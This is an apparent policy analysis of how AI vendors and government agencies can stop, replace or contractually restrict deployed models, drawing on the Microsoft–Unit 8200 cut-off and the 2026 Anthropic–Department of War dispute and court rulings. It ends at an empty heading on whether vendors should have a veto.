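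**Grace periods.** The model could keep running for, say, 14 days after the licence expires, with warnings to its users, to give the agency time to send a courier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts manual renewals, and Petrie suggests using satellite links or physically transporting storage devices in an emergency. But the vendor would have to wait 14 days longer for the model to stop. With a 90-day licence, the model would run for 14 to 104 days after the vendor's decision, and 59 on average.

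Several organisations, such as the vendor, the department and an independent body, could each hold one key, with a licence valid only if enough of them sign.

| Signatures required | Holders who must refuse, or lose their keys, to stop the model | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Three | One |
| Two of three | Two | Two |
| All three | One | Three |

Requiring two of the three signatures is the sensible choice against an enemy, who then can't succeed by stealing one key or bombing one office. But the vendor can't stop the model alone either. It would have to persuade the independent body, which would need people with clearances who can judge the dispute. If all three must sign, the vendor keeps its veto, but an enemy can stop the model by destroying one key. No arrangement gives the vendor a veto and also protects the agency against the loss of the vendor's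 key. Ansari found no prototype of shared control for training runs, a related case, and lists as unsolved what happens when one party doesn't answer.

A control could make the model slower or less capable instead of stopping it. Ansari reports that a design by RAND, a US research institute, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. For most users, that would effectively be a stop, because a summary that took 30 seconds would take 50 minutes. Withdrawing functions one at a time would be more useful. The model might lose its access to tools first and keep answering questions for another month.

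How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. One of Scientific American's interviewees described Claude as sitting on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. If a model like that stops, analysts have to read the documents themselves, which may be slow and costly, but they can prepare for it. For a model that helps to run air defence, the military's objection seems right even with every safeguard in place. A vendor that can accept such a use only with a timed stop should not supply a model for it.

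### Withholding the next model

The vendor can also deliver a model without any lock and later decline to supply its successor. Every Claude update is a complete new model, so Anthropic could do this by not handing over the file. The model already delivered keeps running during an operation, so the military objection hardly applies, and an enemy gains no new way into the system.

The agency can switch to a competing vendor, but its staff would have to remove the old model from each piece of software that uses it.

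A government may also try to force the vendor to cooperate. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its services without restrictions. He excluded the company instead. Even if such an order were lawful, a government could more easily use it to obtain a finished model than to make researchers invent a better one.

There is some evidence that the next model gives a vendor leverage. In April 2026, weeks after President Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, the company announced its Mythos model and discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The episode shows how much the government wanted the model, but because Anthropic was offering it at the time, we can't tell what the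 government would have conceded to get it.

This control works slowly. An agency that is already misusing a model can keep using it for years without the vendor seeing any sign of it. The agency comes under pressure only as rivals' models improve and its own copy falls behind, which its staff can measure by running the same tasks on both. A vendor can therefore use the next model to bargain over the terms of a long relationship, but not to stop an operation quickly.

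## Plan for a cut-off: notice, replacement and the government's own switch

If a vendor only withholds its next model, the agency can go on using the old one for years, but if the service stops outright, the agency has to find a replacement. How long it goes without a model depends on how much notice it had and how long the replacement takes. Two recent cases help to estimate both. In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of Israel's Ministry of Defense, and in 2026 the US government cut itself off from Anthropic.

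### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls it had intercepted in Gaza and the West Bank. CTech, an Israeli technology site, reported that the unit's unofficial motto was "a million calls an hour".

Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and on 15 August the company announced a review. The reviewers couldn't open the files because Microsoft had promised its customers not to read their content in this kind of investigation. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees that the review had relied on the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said the company had never accessed the ministry's content during the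 review.

The records contained evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services. Smith said this supported "elements" of the newspaper's reporting. A cloud operator always has some records of this kind because it has to bill the customer, so it can notice that an account has grown very large or uses a data centre in an unexpected country. But billing records can't show whether the files hold intercepted calls or satellite photographs. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The company might never have looked without those sources.

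On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. He said the review was still under way.

By then, most of the recordings may already have been gone. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, according to a later Guardian article that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in part. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment. Amazon would have been a convenient choice because it and Google had already beaten Microsoft to Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*.

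The unit had fifty days between the first article and the cut-off, and Microsoft's announcement of a review gave it a second warning. The company could hardly have acted faster without relying on an allegation it hadn't checked. A customer can easily save stored data by copying it, but it can't copy a vendor-hosted model because it never has the weights. A warning is therefore less useful to a customer who is misusing a model than to one who is misusing data storage, although the customer can still hurry to finish the work.

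Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, objected that the block could harm national security, because the recordings let the military listen for talk of planned attacks. Any vendor that cuts off an intelligence service will face this objection and usually can't answer it, because the vendor doesn't know what the service has learned from the data.

### Civilian agencies block Claude within days

On the afternoon of Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump published a directive telling every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Many civilian agencies acted at once. The sequence below comes from the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and from news reports.

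| Date | Agency | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform where agencies test AI |
| 27 February | Health and Human Services (HHS) | Told staff it would disable Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| 2 March | State Department | Moved its chatbot to an OpenAI model |
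| 2 March | Treasury | Announced an end to all use; the models were gone by the end of the week |
| 3 March | Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude for Government |
| Early March | Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all its users |

None of these steps required Anthropic to do anything. Dealing with contractors takes longer. State Department staff were told in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor), and each such contract involves another company's software. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

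HHS had only given all its staff access to Claude in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. In its email about disabling the model, the department promised to preserve users' history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. On 2 March, three days after announcing the cut-off, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency should list what depends on each model while the model is still running.

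The State Department switched fastest because it had another vendor's model ready. Its in-house chatbot, StateChat, was using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by the Monday after the directive, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*. The chatbot kept working but got worse in at least one respect. TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’* reports that it had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that its data went only as far as May 2024 after the switch, which probably refers to the end of the new model's training data.

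### The Department of War's 180 days

The Department of War's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in a memo of 5 March. The deadline was 180 days later, on 1 September. (CBS News dates the memo 6 March, which would make the deadline 2 September.) Contractors had the same period to stop using the products in their work for the department. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". An office requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

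Secretary Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude in the meantime, and President Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another vendor. On 26 March the California court suspended the directives but left the department free to change suppliers, and the migration continued.

Replacement was slow at first. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) found some users delaying and others preparing to return to Claude, because they expected the dispute to end. In early June, just over halfway through the period, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

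On 31 August, the day before the deadline, the department announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That gave most staff a choice of vendors but did not replace Claude on classified networks.

No published figure shows how far the removal had gone on 1 September. Nine days later, according to Vincent, Under Secretary Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say what the 90% measured, which could have been systems, users or the volume of prompts. The department had missed its deadline by any of these measures, and the remaining 10% might include the hardest cases.

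On 5 October, 214 days after the memo and 34 days after the deadline, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

**Conflicting accounts of Maven.** Analysts use the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir runs for the department, to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and to identify possible targets. On 10 September Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven, and that the department had used the model for intelligence and for operations against Iran as recently as the week before the October announcement (BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

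Michael had a reason to make the exit look quick and easy. The BBC's sources were largely anonymous, and some had left the department, so their knowledge may have been out of date. The two accounts might also refer to different parts of a very large platform. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the department had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). But Palantir sells the platform, and the ability to change models is one of its selling points. The evidence dates the end of Claude in Maven only to some time between the summer and early October.

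Even the October announcement may not cover every use. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes the department as saying, without qualification, that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But when a television interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities", for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for other uses, such as finding weaknesses in software with the Mythos model. To check whether the removal is complete, an overseer should ask for a list of systems and the date each one stopped using Claude.

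The department controlled the switch, so it could miss its own deadline without losing the model. An agency that uses a vendor-hosted service might lose access if it missed its deadline.

### How long a replacement takes

In February, before the exclusion, people familiar with the dispute said in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* that the military might be without such a powerful tool on its classified networks for three months or longer, and that replacing the capability could take 12 months or more. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department's actual seven months fall between the lowest and highest of these estimates.

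The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A new model can be available on a network long before every office has rebuilt its work around it. Defense One's sources described three jobs that follow the choice of a new model:

- Operators have to reconfigure the data that they feed into it. A model that reads intelligence reports needs them in a form it can process, and a program that worked with Claude may send them in a different one.
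- The department has to re-examine how it shares data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.
- Evaluators have to validate that the new model works as the military expects.

Switching to a model that runs on a different cloud can add to the delay. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was on classified networks early partly because it was the easiest model to deploy on AWS, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud. Google's models run on Google's own cloud, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. A replacement may therefore involve a new cloud operator as well as a new vendor, which gives security officials more to approve.

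Many pieces of software can depend on one model. Maven, for example, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times. Code that Claude wrote keeps running after Claude is removed, but the developers lose the tool they used to maintain it. Prompts are harder to transfer, because wording that gets reliable answers from one model may work badly with another. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found Grok much faster. Neither published test results, so an agency should run its own comparison.

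The removal order also left contractors unsure what they had to remove. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Claude's help. A contractor can comply with an order that covers only the model by disconnecting it, but if the order also covers code the model wrote, someone has to find and rewrite that code, which could take much longer.

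Some offices did without a model for a while. One official said staff used Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had handled before. Manual work like this is a reasonable fallback for an occasional report, but it can't replace a system that processes thousands of images a day.

### Count the days without a model

If the agency starts work on a replacement as soon as it gets notice, a simple formula gives the gap:

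days without a model = replacement time − notice, and never less than zero.

Suppose a replacement takes 90 days, roughly the lowest estimate for the Pentagon. If the model stops without notice, the agency has no model for 90 days. With 30 days' notice the gap is 60 days, and with 180 days' notice there is no gap. If the replacement takes a year, 180 days' notice still leaves a gap of 185 days.

A second vendor shortens the replacement time. Suppose the 90 days consist of 45 for security approval, 30 for adapting software and data feeds, and 15 for testing. An agency that has already approved another vendor's model saves the first 45 days. If it has also adapted its software and tested the model on its own tasks, it may need only a day to redirect the work.

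| Preparation | Replacement time | Gap with no notice | Gap with 30 days' notice | Gap with 180 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second vendor, high estimate | 365 days | 365 days | 335 days | 185 days |
| No second vendor, low estimate | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | None |
| Second vendor approved only | 45 days | 45 days | 15 days | None |
| Second vendor adapted and tested | 1 day | 1 day | None | None |

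The second and third columns of figures matter most to an agency that can't get long notice. If service stops immediately, having a second vendor fully prepared cuts the gap from 90 days to one. Approval alone only halves the gap, so a procurement officer shouldn't treat a second approved product as proof that the agency can switch.

**A late start.** The formula assumes that work begins on the day of the notice. If it begins later, the agency has to add the delay to the replacement time. With 180 days' notice and a 90-day replacement, an agency can lose the first 90 days and still finish in time. If it waits 120 days because its staff expect a settlement, it will have a 30-day gap. The Pentagon's reluctant users were taking this risk, although they were protected because their own department controlled the model. If the 180 days had been a firm deadline on a vendor's service, and the slowest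 office had needed until 5 October, that office would have spent 34 days without a model.

An agency may get its model back before it has finished replacing it. The export-control order of June 2026 stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the government lifted the restrictions after a dispute of some weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. If the stop had lasted three weeks, an agency without a standby would have had no model for that time, and a replacement that took 90 days would have arrived too late to help. For a stop like this, keeping an older model from the same vendor ready is better preparation than planning a replacement, provided that the order doesn't cover the older model too.

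The calculation leaves out days when an agency has a model but it is worse than the one it lost. StateChat spent almost no time without a model, but its users got less up-to-date information. An agency can allow for this by setting a minimum score on its own test tasks and counting every day its model falls below that score as a day without a model.

### Choose a second vendor that won't stop for the same reason

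Having a second vendor protects an agency only if both are unlikely to fail together. An agency that uses both Claude and an OpenAI model through Amazon Bedrock still depends on AWS, which can suspend the agency's access to the whole service. If an agency gets both models through one integrator, a dispute with that company could cut off both.

Whether another vendor can take over also depends on the reason for the cut-off. If a vendor goes bankrupt or loses its security authorisation, a competitor can probably replace it. If the vendor stops service because the agency was spying on the country's own citizens, a competitor may have a similar rule. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both say they rule out mass surveillance of Americans. Unit 8200 may have expected Amazon to be more accommodating than Microsoft, but no public evidence shows what Amazon knew or would have allowed.

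Open-weight models are useful as a last resort. Sankar says the Pentagon now uses one, Nvidia's Nemotron, alongside models from xAI, OpenAI and Google. People who build AI applications on the platform choose their model, and they may be able to switch within minutes if they have prepared prompts for more than one.

The Pentagon did not have this choice when the dispute began. Michael has since said that the department was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the vendor might also have fallen behind its rivals. His argument applies to any agency, but an agency with a standby has to test each new version of two models, train staff on both and check two sets of retention rules. A standby is worth paying for where losing the model would endanger people or stop essential work. For a chatbot that drafts letters, going without a model for a few weeks may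 be cheaper than maintaining a standby.

The same figures would concern a vendor's safety lead, because a standby and long notice both weaken a refusal to serve. If the customer has a tested standby, a refusal interrupts the disputed work for only a day. A vendor that promised 180 days' notice in every case would have to tolerate six more months of the misuse it had discovered. The two sides could agree on an immediate stop for the disputed use and long notice for everything else. Microsoft did something close to this when it disabled certain subscriptions but left Israel's cybersecurity services running.

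### Measure the replacement time before a dispute

An agency first needs a list of where it uses the model. Defense One reported that the Pentagon was still asking its commands in February how much they used Anthropic's products. The list should include contractors' software and automated tasks, since these may have no human user to notice at once that the model has stopped.

The agency can then hold a drill on a quiet day. Administrators block the main model for one office and record how long it takes to resume each task with the standby. They should include tasks that run only once a month, so that they don't first discover them in a real cut-off. The staff who run the drill also need copies of the prompts, test results and standing instructions outside the vendor's service, because the agency may lose access to the originals if its account is closed.

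A drill on an unclassified network can't measure how long officials would take to approve a new model on a classified one. The agency can find out only by taking a second model through the whole process in advance, which will also give it the standby it needs.

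## Read the contract and the law behind it

An agency that can replace a model in a day still needs to know who has the right to force the replacement. Most of the answer is in the contract, but some statutes let the government act outside it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, which began over two restrictions in a usage policy, involved both. By the end of September 2026, one federal court had struck down the department's decision to treat the company as a security risk, and another had upheld a parallel decision under a different law.

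### Find every contract in the chain

Anthropic's partners, whose platforms carried Claude, had agreed to the usage policy for military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Michael's memo refers to the terms of Anthropic's contract with the department's prime contractor. Anthropic also had a separate two-year agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, to help it adopt AI.

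A procurement officer therefore has to read the integrator's contract with the vendor as well as the agency's contract with the integrator. If the integrator has promised to respect the vendor's limits and has also promised the agency every lawful use, it can't keep both promises. The agency may find this out only when the vendor objects.

| Clause | What it decides | What to settle before signing |
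|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Which tasks the vendor may object to | Who decides whether a particular task falls under a limit |
| Lawful use | Whether the vendor may object to a task that the law allows | Whether the clause also covers refusals by the model and its classifiers |
| Exceptions | Whether the vendor can permit a forbidden task | Who answers, how quickly, and what happens if nobody answers |
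| Termination and suspension | Who may end the service | Whether the vendor may stop at once or must wait for a ruling |
| Notice | How much warning the other side gets | Whether the period differs for misuse and for ordinary withdrawal |
| Continuity | Whether the vendor must help during a move to a competitor | How long, at what price, and whether it includes warnings about faults |

### The lawful-use clause

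On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy in which he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The department had been pressing Anthropic for such a clause since the previous autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

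Those two bans still left the department many permitted uses. Anthropic's policy for military work already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that weapons development was also allowed.

A usage policy lets the vendor object that a task breaks the contract even if the task is legal, while a lawful-use clause requires it to argue that the task is illegal. The department's lawyers will normally judge legality first, with facts that the vendor doesn't have. A vendor that disagrees could go to court, but it would have to know about the task.

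Anthropic objected that the law is out of date, telling the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An analyst who can follow a few people by reading purchased records by hand might follow thousands with a model, under rules that Congress wrote when nobody could do that. The department can answer that Congress should close such a gap and that a company has no authority to do so by contract. This is a good answer in principle, though it leaves people unprotected until Congress acts.

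Signing a lawful-use clause doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that the vendor trained to refuse a task will still refuse it. The agency may then argue that the vendor has broken the contract, and the vendor may reply that it agreed to allow the task but didn't promise that the model would do it. The parties can avoid this dispute by agreeing which known refusals the vendor will try to remove.

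### Exceptions granted on request

A vendor can soften a ban by agreeing to exceptions. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders asked in December 2025 for a call in real time. His claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions appears to come from that offer of an exception.

The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions other than its usage policy. It described the real-time call as part of an offer to relax that policy. But an officer who needed an answer within minutes would still have to wait for a company's permission. Both descriptions can be accurate, because without the offer the policy would have barred the use the officer was asking about.

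A clause requiring the vendor's approval matters most when the officer can't reach the vendor. If the contract forbids the task until the vendor agrees, a missed call stops the mission. If the officer may go ahead after 15 minutes and report the decision within a day, the vendor can no longer block the task but still gets a record of what happened. The two sides could also agree on exceptions in advance, such as defending a base against incoming missiles, and require a call only in cases they didn't foresee. The vendor would need an employee with a security clearance on duty at all hours, since the officer may be unable to describe the problem on an unsecured line.

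### Termination, notice and continuity

Federal contracts normally let the government end the work for its own convenience, and they require the contractor to keep working while the two sides settle a dispute. Commercial software terms often let the vendor suspend a customer at once for misuse or non-payment. If an agency's contract includes both sets of terms, the contract should state which set prevails. A vendor's safety lead should check this before relying on the power to suspend service immediately.

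The phase-out of Claude shows why the contract should also cover continued service. Hegseth used a post on X to order Anthropic to keep serving the department. The company was willing to help anyway, so the two sides never had to settle whether the post was binding. Another vendor might be unwilling to help, or bankrupt, so an agency will want a signed commitment.

Congress may also impose duties on suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such rules would give officials earlier warning of faults but would not determine who may stop a model.

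### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The department could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic never disputed that. Instead, Hegseth used two statutes that allow an exclusion to cover subcontractors, so that another company can't supply the excluded product as part of its own. He signed both determinations on 3 March 2026.

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both laws define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

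| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for information technology |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
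| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Required, but the agency may delay it for an urgent security interest |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lawfare, a site about law and national security, noted before the rulings that no court had interpreted either statute and that it knew of no American company the government had designated.

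### Why the California court struck down one exclusion

Michael's memo argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in section 3252. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed because it read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The court held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking difficult questions or insisting on particular terms, since otherwise the Secretary could exclude any company he found arrogant.

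The court also found that the department had skipped steps. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record discussed one. The six identical notices he sent to congressional committees lacked the discussion that the law requires. An obvious alternative was to remove Claude under ordinary procurement rules, with Anthropic's help.

Hegseth's post went further than either statute. It barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers refused to agree to an order blocking this ban, though the government later conceded that it had no legal basis for it.

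Finally, the court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. It relied partly on the department's own behaviour. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". An official who believed that a company was about to sabotage his systems would probably not have written that.

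### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He gave three main reasons: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and a dispute over a military operation overseas had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

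None of these reasons depends on Anthropic having access to a model after delivery, and the government had stopped claiming that it has such access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and might update it. A vendor can therefore count as a supply-chain risk even if it has no way to switch the model off.

The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word has to mean something hostile because it appears in a list beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as Anthropic's later petition quotes it. On that reading, training a model to refuse a task manipulates its design. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble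 intentions", but they held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why.

The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about section 3252. That statute concerns an adversary, while section 4713 covers any person. This difference in wording is the best argument for the majority, because a commander whose model refuses an order during an operation has the same problem whether or not the vendor meant well.

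The argument fits the facts less well. The two bans the department wanted removed existed only in the contract. The majority answered that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might build such limits into Claude's design later. Anthropic could do that only in a new model, which the department would test before accepting. The majority had a stronger case on Claude's general training. Anthropic trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of broad principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A user can check a list of banned tasks in advance, but can't easily predict how a model will apply a principle to a task nobody has tried.

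When considering less intrusive measures, the court accepted the Secretary's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review. The judges were sceptical of Anthropic's claim that the designation had branded it a threat, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. They also thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much.

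### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority's reading of "manipulate" makes the rest of the definition pointless. Judges often interpret a general verb that follows "or otherwise" in light of the specific verbs listed before it. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both describe hostile acts, so she would limit "otherwise manipulate" to subversion or deception. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes, even if the terms are lawful and enforced in good faith.

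Her reading also has a problem, because the list includes "extract data", which a company can do without malice. But it better explains why Congress wrote "maliciously". If every act that controls a product's design already counted, the government would never need to prove that an act was malicious.

### Where the two courts really conflict

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but their findings on the Constitution are harder to reconcile, even though they reviewed separate decisions. The California court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling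 for limits on AI.

Both motives may have played a part. The refusal came first and would explain a decision to stop buying Claude, but it does not explain a ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military suppliers, or the Secretary's complaint about "arrogance and betrayal". The ban and the complaint fit better with a wish to punish, and both were part of the case in California.

The courts also disagreed about when a vendor must get a hearing. The California court saw no emergency that could excuse the lack of one, since the department itself decides when a new Claude model goes onto its systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. A vendor that receives such a designation should therefore expect to argue its case after it has lost the work.

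### What the ruling means for other off switches

Lawyers pointed out that the D.C. Circuit's reading covers ordinary features of commercial software. According to the National Law Review, an online service that can cut off customers for non-payment could be said to "deny" the government access, and a developer that can push updates could be said to "manipulate" its product. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for creating uncertainty for contractors.

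These warnings describe what the government could do. The statute still requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary, and no agency is going to exclude every supplier. But a supplier that falls out of favour has little protection if a court defers to the Secretary on necessity and accepts a clean break as a reason to skip milder measures.

The ruling affects the three ways of running a model differently. The majority's new reading seems to cover every power a vendor has when it hosts its own service, from disabling a key to retiring a version. Once a vendor has handed over its weights, the agency has only the vendor's training and its next model to worry about, but the department excluded Anthropic anyway. OpenAI says it controls its classifiers on the classified networks. If so, that control is also a power to manipulate how a model works under the majority's reading. The department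 has chosen to accept it, but could reverse that decision.

A vendor does better to list its restrictions in the contract the agency signs than to hide them, although a later Secretary may still find them unacceptable. Vendors may react to this case by hiding their restrictions, since Anthropic's openness about its training helped the government. But a concealed restriction looks much more like sabotage and might meet even the narrower definition in section 3252.

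The exclusion is a more immediate problem for integrators because a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars them from using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers, for example, personnel software that runs on Claude and also handles staff who work on a defence contract. The National Law Review expects that some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Anthropic would then lose some of the business that Hegseth had tried to take from it with an unlawful order.

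Civilian agencies are in a different position, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the government as a whole. The California court's permanent injunction also stands, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. An official who reads that Anthropic "won" or "lost" should check which statute and whose contracts the report is about.

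### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (a rehearing en banc). According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also objects that the Secretary bypassed the law's notice safeguards. The majority had treated such shortcomings as harmless because it believed an earlier hearing would not have changed his decision.

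Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the company on what the statute means. He contrasts the majority's use of a dictionary with what members of Congress said about the threats they had in mind. Their statements are useful evidence of the statute's purpose, but many judges give such evidence little weight if they think the text is clear.

Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and Secretary of Defense, urged the full court to take the case, as did a group of former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the number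 of contractors the new definition could cover.

The court had announced no decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The exclusion remains in force until the court acts, and contractors have to comply with it.

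### The threat to compel Anthropic

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and make it supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

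The California court saw a contradiction between the two threats, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The department could reply that a product can be both essential and unreliable, and that forcing the vendor to drop its restrictions would remove what makes it unreliable. That reply works for a dispute about contract terms. It works badly for the fear in Michael's memo that the company would sabotage its own model, because nobody would want to force a company to do work they expected it to sabotage.

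An order under the act would also have been easier to apply to the contract than to the model. The government could in principle have made Anthropic delete the two bans from the contract without any engineering. To remove refusals from the weights, Anthropic's researchers would have had to train a new model against their will, and the department would have had trouble judging whether they had done it well. Hegseth never issued such an order, so no court has decided whether the act allows the government to force either change. A vendor should still allow for compulsion when it promises the public that its models will never serve a certain purpose.

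### Should a vendor have a veto?

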